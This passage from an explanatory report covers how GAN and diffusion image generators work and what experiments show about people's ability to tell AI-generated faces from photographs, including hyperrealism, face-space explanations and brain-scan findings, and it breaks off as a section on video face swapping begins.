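StyleGAN3 also has visible faults. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) describes banding in the skin of nearly every sample in a hand-picked set, and one face with near-hexagonal patterns in the glasses and no eyelashes. Gray and colleagues trained viewers with StyleGAN3 faces, pointing out an odd hairline, a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth and three incisors where there should be four. Teeth still move wrongly when the head turns, possibly because the discriminator favours front teeth at certain pixel positions.

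### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise. Unlike a GAN, it has no discriminator. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that pictures made this way can match the quality of those made by GANs.

In training, the program takes a photograph x₀, picks a step t between 1 and 1,000 at random, and mixes in random noise ε:

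xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

A fixed schedule sets ᾱₜ, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the mixture changes like this:

| Step | Photograph multiplied by | Noise multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. The program always has a record of the actual noise because it added that noise to the picture.

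To make a new picture, the program fills a grid with random noise and treats it as step 1,000. The network predicts the noise, and the program removes a small part of it, adds a little fresh noise and moves to step 999. Large shapes emerge first and details last. Jumping straight from step 1,000 to the end would produce a blur, because many faces are compatible with the same noise and the prediction with the smallest squared error is close to their average.

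Ho and colleagues' model generated faces of 256 by 256 pixels after training on celebrity portraits. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, the model had an FID of 3.17, compared with 3.26 for a version of StyleGAN2 that also worked without labels.

Running a network a thousand times is slow, especially for large pictures. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) reduced the computation needed by removing noise from a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

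### Following a text description

*A-STAR* (2023) describes the usual process. One network converts the prompt, the user's description of the picture, into lists of numbers. The program then generates random noise, removes it step by step and decodes the result into a picture. At each step, a mechanism called cross-attention calculates how strongly each word should influence each part of the picture. If the prompt mentions a cat and a bird, the word "cat" mainly affects the area where the cat is forming.

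The text often has too little influence without a further method, classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program occasionally replaces the caption with an empty one, so the same network learns to predict noise both with and without a description. When generating, it combines the two predictions, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains:

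guided prediction = without text + s × (with text − without text)

Suppose the network predicts a noise value of 0.2 for one pixel without the text and 0.3 with it. At s = 1 the result is 0.3. At s = 5 it is 0.2 + 5 × 0.1, or 0.7, so the effect of the text is five times as large. Higher values of s make pictures fit the description better but less varied. Ho and Salimans compare this to truncation in GANs, although truncation pushes the picture towards an average face, while guidance pushes it towards the description.

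A diffusion model trained on captioned pictures can depict a named person in a chosen scene. If many of those pictures are photographs of a film star, the model learns to associate the star's name with the face, and it uses what it has learned from other pictures to add "on a fishing boat". FFHQ's photographs are close crops of faces without such captions. StyleGAN has no text input either, so someone who wanted a particular person had to search for a w that produced the right face. In 2019 tests by Karras and colleagues, this search reproduced StyleGAN2's own pictures almost perfectly, but its versions of real photographs clearly differed from the originals. Choosing a separate w for each layer gives a closer match, but it still can't put the person in a chosen scene.

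The early face GANs had this limit, but GANs in general did not. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) had already introduced a GAN that generated images from text descriptions.

Image generators can also depict people who aren't famous. *DreamBooth* (2022) showed that three to five pictures of a subject are enough to train an existing diffusion model to associate the subject with a unique code word, which users can then put in any prompt. Its demonstrations used animals and objects, but the method also works for people. Many current services don't need this training because users can upload reference pictures instead. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators up to 1 October 2026, reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference pictures and can keep five people consistent from one picture to the next. Consistency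 in a person's appearance across several pictures is therefore weak evidence that any of them is genuine.

### Image generators in 2026

Wu and colleagues report that most current image generators use diffusion, though their designs vary. Many now use a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the noise. Companies such as Alibaba publish the trained networks of some models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without the company's filters.

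The makers of the leading commercial services disclose less. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, unlike DALL·E, its earlier diffusion model. An autoregressive model represents a picture as a sequence of tokens, small units from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts them one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words (*Vision-centric generative AI models*, 2026).

GPT-4o may combine autoregression and diffusion. A sample picture in OpenAI's launch post shows a whiteboard diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels. The newsletter Interconnects likewise guessed that an autoregressive model makes a first version and a diffusion model finishes it. Neither source confirms that GPT-4o works this way.

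OpenAI released Images 2.0 in 2026 but declined to say which method it uses, calling the model "GPT for images", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Nano Banana Pro builds on Gemini 3 Pro, a general model for text, pictures and other input, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture. Outsiders therefore can't always tell which artefacts to expect from a new commercial generator until they examine its pictures.

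## Can people tell generated faces from photographs?

Most viewers judge a face without knowing which generator made it or which faults to look for. In experiments where guessing would score 50%, their average accuracy has ranged from 43% to 85%.

### Faces from StyleGAN2

Nightingale and Farid (2022) ran the best-known early experiment, published as *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. They used 400 faces generated by StyleGAN2 and 400 photographs from FFHQ, the Flickr collection Nvidia had used to train StyleGAN2. Each of 315 participants judged 128 faces, one at a time. The participants were right 48% of the time, with a sensitivity (d′) of −0.09, so they could not tell the generated faces from the real ones.

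Another 219 people had a short lesson on spotting generated faces, then learned after each answer whether they were right. They scored 59% (d′ = 0.46). The feedback probably contributed little, since they did no better on the second half of the faces than on the first. Gray and colleagues have since tested training on people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

A third group of 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, with no name or message attached, on a scale from 1 to 7. The generated faces averaged 4.82 and the photographs 4.48, a small difference. The experiment did not test whether a generated portrait would make anyone more likely to believe a stranger or send them money.

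### Invented people and celebrities

Kramer and colleagues wanted to generate faces that matched the expression, background and lighting of particular photographs, which is hard to do with StyleGAN2. They uploaded 96 of Nightingale and Farid's photographs to ChatGPT and, for each one, asked for a fictional person in an otherwise matching picture. ChatGPT sent instructions to the diffusion model DALL·E, which made the pictures.

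The generated pictures were of consistently high quality, while the Flickr photographs varied in lighting and sharpness. Kramer and colleagues therefore adjusted the colour temperature, saturation, brightness, contrast and blur of each generated picture by hand until it resembled the photograph it was paired with. They did not alter the photographs.

In the first experiment, 110 people each judged 96 faces, half of them generated, and nobody saw both pictures from a pair. They got 43% right (d′ = −0.50) and clearly leaned towards answering "real" (c = +0.51). They judged 58% of the photographs to be real, and the overall score implies that they judged about 72% of the generated faces to be real. Psychologists call it hyperrealism when people judge generated faces to be real more often than photographs.

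A score this far below chance means that people responded to some difference between the two sets but interpreted it the wrong way round. They also tended to misjudge the same photographs that Nightingale and Farid's participants had mistaken for fakes (a correlation of 0.66).

The other three experiments used 100 celebrities, most of them Hollywood actors. ChatGPT would not generate a picture of a celebrity from a name, but when the researchers uploaded a photograph without a name, it usually produced a new picture of the same person in a different pose. In the second experiment, 115 people saw one picture at a time with the celebrity's name above it. They were right 52% of the time (d′ = 0.10), which is not significantly better than guessing.

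After each answer, these participants rated how well they had known the celebrity's face beforehand. Kramer and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how this affected their answers:

| | Least familiar faces | Most familiar faces |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs accepted as real | 59% | 79% |
| Generated pictures recognised as generated | 34% | 29% |

Knowing the face helped people accept genuine photographs, but it also made them slightly more likely to accept fakes. These estimates imply that d′ rose from about −0.2 to 0.3, while c rose from about 0.3 to 0.7. Much of the effect of familiarity was therefore that people answered "real" more readily. A fan has seen an actor's face in many lights and with many expressions, and may treat a slightly wrong likeness as one more variation.

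Comparison photographs helped more. In the third experiment, 127 people saw the picture they had to judge between two other photographs of the same celebrity, both labelled as real. They scored 58% (d′ = 0.46), and their tendency to answer "real" almost disappeared. By the model's estimates, they recognised 56% of the generated pictures, compared with 32% without the extra photographs. They also accepted fewer genuine pictures as real, 62% instead of 70%.

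The fourth experiment removed the labels. Its 120 participants saw three pictures of a celebrity, knew that at most one was generated, and had to pick out the fake or answer that all three were real. They were right 41% of the time. Kramer and colleagues compare this with 25%, the score for choosing at random among the four answers, but always answering "all real" would have scored 50%.

These participants had some ability to pick out a fake among three pictures, though they missed it two times out of three. When all three pictures were real, they wrongly picked one as a fake half the time. If they had picked one just as often when a fake was present, and had chosen blindly, they would have found the fake about 17% of the time. They found it 33% of the time.

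### An average of 85%

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) also started from FFHQ photographs, but its participants did far better. Kim and Kim gave 70 photographs to both ChatGPT-4o, with its own image generator, and Google's Imagen 3. Each system wrote a prompt to recreate each photograph, then made a new portrait from that prompt.

Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 volunteers aged 20 to 69 took the test on their own phones or computers. After four practice faces with feedback, each person judged 10 photographs and 10 generated portraits, with no time limit and no further feedback. The average score was 85.2%, and half the participants scored 90% or more.

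Participants found ChatGPT-4o's portraits harder to identify as generated than Imagen 3's. Phone users identified 80% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits, while computer users identified 83% and 92%. The overall results imply that people accepted about 86% of the photographs as real, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 2.1. Someone who was guessing would almost never score 18 out of 20.

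These participants typically answered within about three seconds, and on phones they were half a second quicker to recognise a generated portrait than to accept a photograph as real, so many of the generated portraits must have had something conspicuous about them. Phone users who said they had looked at texture scored 4 percentage points higher than others of the same age and sex, after allowing for the other clues they mentioned. For those who said they had looked for a painting-like appearance, the difference was 2.4 points.

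Ivory and colleagues found a result between these extremes. They showed 172 people aged 18 to 30 a mixture of 20 FFHQ photographs and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. The participants, who all used a computer and had seen labelled examples of both kinds beforehand, got 65% right.

### Pictures of people and pictures in general

Three larger or more varied tests used pictures that show more than a face. Two of them covered only pictures of people.

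Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, tested how well people could tell generated pictures from photographs, using close portraits, full-length figures and groups. They made more than 3,000 pictures with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, kept the 450 most convincing, and added 149 photographs. In the main phase, from February to June 2024, 37,568 visitors to a public website gave about 540,000 answers. The visitors correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs.

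Both figures leave out pictures that more than 90% of visitors got right (68 generated and 4 real), so visitors did better on the full set. Close portraits were harder than average. Visitors correctly identified 73% of the generated ones and 71% of the real ones. These portraits usually have simple poses and blurred backgrounds, which leave fewer places for mistakes to show.

The second test, in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), is much smaller. Pavão selected photographs of men and women from a large web collection and used their original captions as prompts for Midjourney v7, running each prompt several times and keeping the most realistic result. The 165 participants, who probably knew more about AI than most people, averaged 54% accuracy.

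The third test was an online quiz from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab that covered images in general, including landscapes, cities and objects. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 answers that some 12,500 people gave in the first week of August 2024. They deliberately included both easy and difficult fakes. Players got 62% right overall. According to Mynavi News (2025), they did best on pictures of people, at about 65%, compared with about 59% for landscapes and similar scenes.

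The 62% therefore doesn't measure how well people judge faces. Kamali and colleagues found portraits relatively difficult, but they compared portraits with other pictures of people, while the quiz compared people with landscapes, so the 62% is also compatible with their finding.

In the table, the values of d′ with one decimal place are estimates from the published percentages.

| Experiment | What the pictures show | Source of the generated pictures | Correct | d′ |
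|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | Faces | StyleGAN2 | 48% | −0.09 |
| Kramer and colleagues, first experiment | Faces of invented people | ChatGPT with DALL·E, adjusted by hand | 43% | −0.50 |
| Kramer and colleagues, second experiment | Faces of celebrities | ChatGPT with DALL·E, adjusted by hand | 52% | 0.10 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Faces | Adobe Firefly | 65% | 0.8 |
| Kim and Kim | Faces | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% | 2.1 |
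| Kamali and colleagues | People, close up and in wider scenes | Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, picked by hand | 75% | 1.3 |
| Pavão | People, close up and in wider scenes | Midjourney v7, picked by hand | 54% | 0.2 |
| Roca and colleagues | Images in general | Several diffusion models and a GAN | 62% | 0.6 |

Accuracy also varies widely between pictures and between people. In Pavão's test, the share of correct answers ranged from 26% for the most misleading picture to 87% for the easiest. In Kamali and colleagues' study, 34% of visitors who judged at least ten pictures got nine or ten of the first ten right, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

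### Matching and selecting the pictures

The widest gap in the table is between Kramer and colleagues' 43% and Kim and Kim's 85%. Both teams used photographs from FFHQ, generated pictures to match them, and set no time limit, so most of the gap must come from the generated pictures, the participants or the preparation.

Hand adjustment is the most likely main cause. Kramer and colleagues changed the blur, contrast and colours to reduce differences in look between the generated and real pictures. Kim and Kim report no such step. They only covered one corner of every picture, real or generated, with a small white patch, so that no mark there could show which pictures were generated. A clean, slightly painted look could therefore still distinguish the generated portraits from amateur snapshots, and the participants who looked for it did better.

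A less advanced generator can't explain Kim and Kim's higher score, since ChatGPT-4o's own image generator is newer than DALL·E. Practice might explain some of the difference. Kim and Kim's volunteers saw four faces with feedback, which could be enough to teach people what a shared sheen means, whereas Kramer and colleagues' participants had no feedback to correct a wrong idea. Kim and Kim's volunteers also came through online communities and social media, and may have been unusually interested in AI. Neither team showed the same viewers each generated face before and after adjustment, which would have measured the adjustment's effect directly.

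Forgers can adjust their pictures too, and discard the failures. To measure the effect of such selection, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of the pictures they had chosen and generated at least 11 new ones from each one's prompt, without picking the best. The chosen pictures were harder to recognise as generated than 84% of the new ones. On average, selection lowered viewers' accuracy by 8 percentage points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly.

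Which of these results applies best depends on whether someone can select the pictures. Somebody who needs one convincing portrait for a false profile can generate fifty and use the best, so the tests with selected pictures are a fair guide. But an operation that produces thousands of pictures automatically can't inspect each one, so viewers will probably catch a larger share of them.

### The choice of generator

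Newer generators usually make more convincing pictures, but the experiments don't show a steady decline in people's scores. The clearest evidence of such a decline comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that American adults recognised about 71% of pictures from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. These figures cover AI images in general, not just faces, and they measure only recall, the share of AI images people identify, which can also fall because people become less suspicious.

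The results for Midjourney's pictures of people fit this trend. Participants in Kamali and colleagues' study recognised 76% of the portraits generated by versions 5 and 6, while those in Pavão's study recognised 52% of the pictures generated by version 7. Both teams picked the most realistic pictures, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the studies also used different photographs and participants.

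GANs were one of the oldest methods in Microsoft's quiz, but the faces they produced were among the hardest to detect. Players missed them 55% of the time, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). Roca and colleagues attribute this to the training pictures. GANs trained on amateur photographs produce faces that look like amateur photographs, while the makers of popular diffusion models have tuned them towards a polished studio style that the public has learned to recognise. Users can still ask a recent model for a casual snapshot instead. The only other fakes that players missed more than half the time were local edits, in which AI had replaced one object in a real photograph.

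Kim and Kim's portraits date from July 2025, so their 85% figure may not hold for the generators of late 2026. They also warn against concluding that people are getting better at the task. Greater exposure to AI pictures might have helped their participants, but a single test can't show change over time.

### Viewing time, device and age

Kamali and colleagues varied the viewing time at random, so their results show its effect directly. People recognised 72% of the generated pictures when they had one second to look, 77% with five seconds, 80% with ten and 82% with twenty. Accuracy on photographs also rose from 72% to 77% within five seconds but then levelled off, perhaps because a longer look can reveal a definite mistake in a fake but can't prove that a photograph is genuine.

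Extra time helped most with objects that couldn't work as shown, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. These objects are often away from the main subject, so a long look may help less with a tightly cropped face. Slower answers were also more accurate in Pavão's test, but people chose how long to take, and careful people may have been both slower and more accurate.

Viewing time explains little of the disagreement about faces. Kim and Kim's participants chose to take about as long as Ivory and colleagues allowed theirs, but scored 20 points higher.

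Phones seem to make the task somewhat harder. In Kim and Kim's study, computer users scored 3.7 points higher than phone users, though people chose their own device and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Kramer and colleagues excluded phones, which should have raised their participants' scores relative to Kim and Kim's.

The effect of age was larger, especially on phones. Accuracy fell by 0.61 points per year of age among phone users and by 0.23 among computer users, or about 24 and 9 points over forty years. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points lower than men. There was no such gap on computers, but few older people used a computer. Part of the decline with age was associated with lower confidence and less experience with AI images.

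*Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* reports a similar result. People judged portraits in which AI had improved the results of dental treatment, and older viewers were more likely to think the portraits were real. Kramer and colleagues' first group had an average age of 41, so age could explain a few points of their low score, but nowhere near forty.

### Expecting fakes

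People in all these tests were told that some of the pictures were fake, but their reactions differed between tests. Visitors to Kamali and colleagues' website at first called 63% of pictures fake, then became less suspicious after the first few. Kramer and colleagues' participants had a strong tendency to answer "real". They knew that the test included a few obviously generated faces as attention checks, and these distorted faces may have led them to expect every fake to look distorted.

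Suspicion can lead people to reject real photographs, as Microsoft's quiz shows. Of more than 1,000 images, the three that misled the most players were all genuine photographs from the United States National Archives. Only 12.6% of players judged a picture of American troops in Afghanistan to be real. Its light and colours look unusual, and a fast shutter has frozen a helicopter's rotor blades.

A difference in suspicion can't fully explain the gap between Kramer and colleagues' result and Kim and Kim's, because the two also differ in d′. Suspicion matters more outside the laboratory, where people aren't told how many fakes to expect and the great majority of faces may be genuine. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 faces in someone's news feed are generated, and the person does as well as Kim and Kim's average participant. They would flag about 42 of the generated faces but also about 136 of the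 950 photographs, so about three out of four faces they called fake would be real.

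## Why do generated faces look real?

The leading explanation for why people might call generated faces real more often than photographs is that generated faces are unusually close to the average face. This makes them look familiar and well proportioned, which viewers take as signs of a real person. The evidence is strongest for White faces generated by StyleGAN2, while results for other faces and generators conflict.

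### Face space

In face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991, every face is a point in a space with many dimensions. Each dimension is one way in which faces differ, such as nose length or the distance between the eyes, and the average face lies at the centre. Psychologists don't know which dimensions people use, but they can estimate a face's position by asking people how much it would stand out in a crowd.

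Suppose faces varied in only two dimensions, nose length and eye spacing, each measured in standard deviations from the average. A face with values of 1 and 0.5 would lie √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.1, from the centre. A face with values of 3 and 2 would lie about 3.6 away. Few faces are that far out, so people remember the second face easily. Many faces lie close to the first, so people confuse it with others more often, but it also tends to look more familiar and attractive.

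Few faces are close to average in every respect. If faces vary along independent dimensions that each follow a normal curve, about 39% lie within one standard deviation of the average face when there are two dimensions, but fewer than 2 in 10,000 do when there are ten. An extremely average face can therefore seem familiar even though it is rare.

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) predicted that StyleGAN2's faces would be closer to the average face than real ones are, because such networks favour the most common features of their training photographs. Truncation, when used, also makes the faces more average.

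### White faces from StyleGAN2

Miller and colleagues reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's results by race. Viewers called 69.5% of the generated White faces real, but only 52.2% of the photographs of White people. For faces of other races, the two figures were almost the same (50.5% and 51.3%). About 69% of StyleGAN2's training photographs show White people, so the network may have learned to make White faces especially well. Psychologists don't know whether people have one face space or a separate one for each group. Miller and colleagues suggest investigating this by comparing a GAN trained on equal numbers of faces of each race with GANs trained separately on different groups.

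They then ran a new experiment with the White faces. Each of 124 White Americans aged 18 to 50 judged 50 generated faces and 50 photographs, with no time limit. The participants called 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the photographs real, and their sensitivity (d′) was −0.49. Four of the five faces most often judged real were generated, and four of the five most often judged AI were photographs.

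To find out what had misled viewers in the first experiment, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people to rate the same faces. Each person rated one of 14 attributes and didn't know that any of the faces were generated. The researchers then compared the attributes on which the generated faces differed from the photographs with the attributes that had made viewers more likely to answer "real".

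| How viewers used the difference | Attributes |
|---|---|
| In the wrong direction | Proportion, familiarity, memorability |
| In the right direction | Attractiveness, symmetry, consistent lighting |
| Not at all | Averageness, image quality, expressiveness |

The generated faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the photographs, and people took all three as signs of a real person. Proportion had more than four times the effect of either of the others. The generated faces were also more average, but this didn't affect people's answers once the analysis accounted for the other attributes. If averageness matters, it seems to do so through the impressions that come with it.

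A program that used only the 14 ratings could tell the generated faces from the photographs with 94% accuracy. So people could see the relevant differences but drew the wrong conclusions from them.

The 14 attributes appear to explain about half of the effect, although Miller and colleagues conclude that they explain most of it. In their data, the standardised difference in how often people called the two kinds of face real was −0.41, and −0.22 remained after allowing for the attributes. "Proportional" may also partly mean "natural-looking", in which case it describes the impression of realness without explaining it.

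### Misplaced confidence

People in this experiment also rated how sure they were of each answer. Those who mistook more generated faces for real ones were more confident in their answers about those faces (a correlation of 0.39). With photographs, people who made more mistakes were less confident. About half of the participants judged generated faces to be real more often than photographs and also had confidence that was a misleading guide to whether they were right.

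Miller and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate their ability. A simpler explanation may be that someone who relies on a misleading clue feels surest when the clue is strongest, which is also when they are most likely to be wrong.

The results from Ivory and colleagues fit this explanation. Their viewers could tell Adobe Firefly's faces from photographs fairly well, and were more confident on average when they were right (3.83 out of 5) than when they were wrong (3.51). Viewers' confidence may help them judge one generator's faces but mislead them about another's, and they rarely know which generator made a picture.

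### What super-recognisers notice

Some people do interpret averageness correctly. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) tested 36 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. The super-recognisers scored 7% higher than 89 motivated volunteers and 15% higher than a typical sample. According to Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, the researchers had removed pictures with obvious flaws, and some ordinary volunteers did better than some super-recognisers.

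In *Too good to be true*, Dunn and colleagues also used face-recognition networks to estimate where each face lay in face space, and found that the generated faces were closer to the centre than the real ones. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI the closer it was to the centre, but the ordinary volunteers were not. This supports the idea that generated faces are too average, though the evidence isn't fully independent, since four of the paper's six authors also worked on *AI Hyperrealism*.

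Averageness plays a much smaller role when it is measured differently. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, used software to locate 478 points on the face in each of 400 photographs, 400 StyleGAN2 images and 400 Firefly images. They sorted the faces into eight groups by sex and race, and calculated how far each face was from the average photograph in its group. StyleGAN2's faces were about 13% closer to the average than the photographs, and Firefly's about 11% closer.

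Within each group, however, viewers were not significantly worse at recognising the more average generated faces. There may be a weak effect, since accuracy fell with averageness in all eight groups of StyleGAN2 faces, by 1 to 5 percentage points per standard deviation. But these faces were only about half a standard deviation more average than the photographs, so even the steepest decline would account for 2 or 3 points, far less than the gap of about 15 points that Miller and colleagues found.

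The two results are compatible if a face's shape is only part of what makes it look average. The 478 points don't record skin texture or colouring, which may affect a recognition network's measurements. Ivory and Nightingale also suggest that super-recognisers may be responding to another clue that they mistake for averageness.

### Age and the anterior insula

A study from the University of Florida, which the university announced in November 2026, found hyperrealism in both younger and older adults. Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, showed each participant 40 photographs and 40 StyleGAN2 faces on plain grey backgrounds while a scanner recorded brain activity. Each face appeared for three seconds before a rating scale joined it for another three. The analysis of the ratings covered 147 people and used a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real):

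| Age | Average rating of photographs | Average rating of generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 37 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 60 to 89 | 0.17 | 1.28 |

Older and younger adults rated the photographs similarly, but older adults were considerably more likely to believe the generated faces were real. A general tendency to trust pictures should have raised older adults' ratings of the photographs too, so it doesn't explain the difference.

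The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) attributes the effect to faces being generated as an average of many others. But StyleGAN2 doesn't blend photographs. Washburn and colleagues also found hyperrealism without using truncation, which pulls faces closer to the average, so that extra pull isn't necessary for the effect. They picked the best generated faces by hand but chose the photographs at random, which may have contributed to the difference in ratings.

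The scans focused on the anterior insula, a region deep in the brain that helps pick out important information, including signs that a face may be untrustworthy. In the 126 people with usable scans, this region was less active when they rated a face as more real, and less active for generated faces than for photographs. Washburn and colleagues interpret this as a weaker warning signal.

The scans show that activity in this region is correlated with people's judgements, but not that low activity makes a face look real. The insula may respond less once someone has decided that nothing is wrong. A quality such as attractiveness might also affect both the judgement and the brain activity. The analysis covered all six seconds each face was on screen, so it can't separate seeing the face from choosing a rating. The two findings also overlap, because if activity falls as ratings rise, it will tend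 to be lower for generated faces, which received higher ratings.

The insula is also active in many other situations, including when people process sensations from their own bodies, so its activity isn't a direct measure of suspicion. To test whether this activity influences people's judgements, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the judgements changed.

The insula also doesn't explain the effect of age. The gap between the ratings of generated faces and photographs was more than four times as large in older adults as in younger adults, but the scans showed no significant age difference in the insula. Washburn and colleagues suggest that the insula may become less sensitive with age, or that other regions are responsible. Some visual areas responded more to generated faces than to photographs, especially in younger adults. Younger adults may therefore have registered a difference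 that older adults missed.

### Other generators and other photographs

Ivory and colleagues found the opposite of hyperrealism with Firefly, a diffusion model. Their 172 participants were right 65% of the time, calling about 74% of the photographs real but only 43% of the generated faces. They also thought the generated faces would stand out slightly more in a crowd than the real ones, whereas Miller and colleagues' raters thought the generated faces would stand out less.

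Skin may be part of the reason. People who said they had paid more attention to smooth skin were better at telling Firefly's faces from real ones. Viewers in Miller and colleagues' study also treated smooth skin as a sign of AI, but it barely helped them, presumably because the skin in StyleGAN2's faces was much like the skin in the photographs.

*AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two kinds of generator directly, also reports that diffusion faces look less realistic than GAN faces, but that people trusted them more. On a scale from 1 to 7, the diffusion faces averaged 4.70 for trustworthiness, the GAN faces 4.36 and the photographs 4.03, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*.

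The first experiment by Kramer and colleagues found hyperrealism with a generator other than StyleGAN2 and a mostly non-White set of faces. DALL·E is also a diffusion model, yet people called its faces real about 14 percentage points more often than the photographs. Only a quarter of the photographs showed White people, and the generated faces matched them in ethnicity. White faces alone could have produced the 14-point gap only if the gap among them was about 56 points, so the effect almost certainly extended to other groups.

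Kramer and colleagues adjusted the generated pictures by hand to resemble the photographs. StyleGAN2's pictures need less adjustment because the model was trained on the same Flickr collection that supplied the photographs in all these experiments. Hyperrealism may therefore depend on both a regular, familiar-looking face and a picture with the lighting and sharpness of an ordinary snapshot. Nobody has yet tested this by varying the two separately.

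The choice of photographs could also matter. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) compared photographs from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection, with matching generated faces from a commercial website. All the faces were White, had neutral expressions, and were shown in greyscale, cropped to an oval. The 54 participants correctly identified about 65% of the real faces and about 65% of the generated ones, so there was no hyperrealism even with White faces.

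The same participants had earlier taken a memory test, in which they saw two faces and had to choose the one they had seen before. They were right more often when that face was generated (72.9%) than when it was real (66.6%), which seems to contradict the idea that generated faces are less memorable. The results for each type of pair suggest otherwise:

| Face seen before | Other face | Correct |
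|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 74.8% |
| Generated | Generated | 65.5% |
| Generated | Real | 79.8% |
| Real | Generated | 58.2% |

People did better when both faces were real than when both were generated. The advantage for generated faces came entirely from pairs with one of each, where the generated face was the right answer half the time but people chose it about 61% of the time. Face-space theory predicts this pattern for faces near the centre, which seem familiar but are easy to confuse with one another.

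### The presumption that pictures are genuine

Hyperrealism is different from the general habit of assuming that pictures are genuine. That habit makes people call more generated faces real, but it also makes them call more photographs real, so it can't make fakes seem more real than photographs. For example, a viewer who can't tell the two apart (d′ = 0) and leans moderately towards "real" (c = +0.5) would call 69% of the generated faces real and 69% of the photographs.

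The table lists sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) separately for several experiments. Both values come from the overall percentages, so they differ slightly from published averages of individual scores.

| Experiment | Generated faces called real | Photographs called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, White faces | 70% | 52% | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Nightingale and Farid, other faces | 51% | 51% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
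| Miller and colleagues | 66% | 51% | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Kramer and colleagues, first experiment | 72% | 58% | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Ivory and colleagues | 43% | 74% | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Sulimani and colleagues | 35% | 65% | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Viewers in Miller and colleagues' study and in Ivory and colleagues' study were equally inclined to answer "real", but one group mistook generated faces for real ones while the other could often tell them apart. The groups must therefore have differed in how the faces looked to them rather than in how trusting they were.

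Nightingale and Farid's results show that c also depends on the faces, not just on the habits of the people judging them. The same people judged all the faces in that experiment, but they leaned towards "real" only with White ones. They accepted photographs of White people no more often than other photographs, so the leaning came from the convincing generated White faces.

Beliefs about a picture can also affect how people process it. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people photographs and faces made with Stable Diffusion. Some had labels stating their origin, and some of those labels were false. Scalp electrodes recorded no clear difference between responses to generated and real faces, but the responses changed with the label. This doesn't contradict the insula result, because scalp recordings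 measure something different, and the researchers had chosen generated faces that other people consistently recognised as artificial.

Experiments probably underestimate how readily people assume that pictures are genuine. Ivory and colleagues point out that telling participants some faces are fake should make them suspicious, and that people outside the laboratory get no such warning. If their participants' bias towards answering "real" rose from +0.2 to +1.0, they would catch about 27% of generated faces instead of 58%, even with the same ability to see the difference.

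## How are faces swapped in video, and do viewers notice?

To swap a face in a video, software has to replace it in every frame. Viewers who know that some videos are fake usually do better than chance at spotting the swaps, but still miss many.

### One encoder and two decoders

The classic method uses an autoencoder, a neural network with two parts. The encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. Training adjusts both parts until the rebuilt picture closely resembles the original. The list is too short to record every pixel, so it has to capture the most important features, such as the angle of the head and the shape of the mouth.

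To put B's face on A's body, the software trains one encoder on pictures of both people but gives each person a separate decoder:

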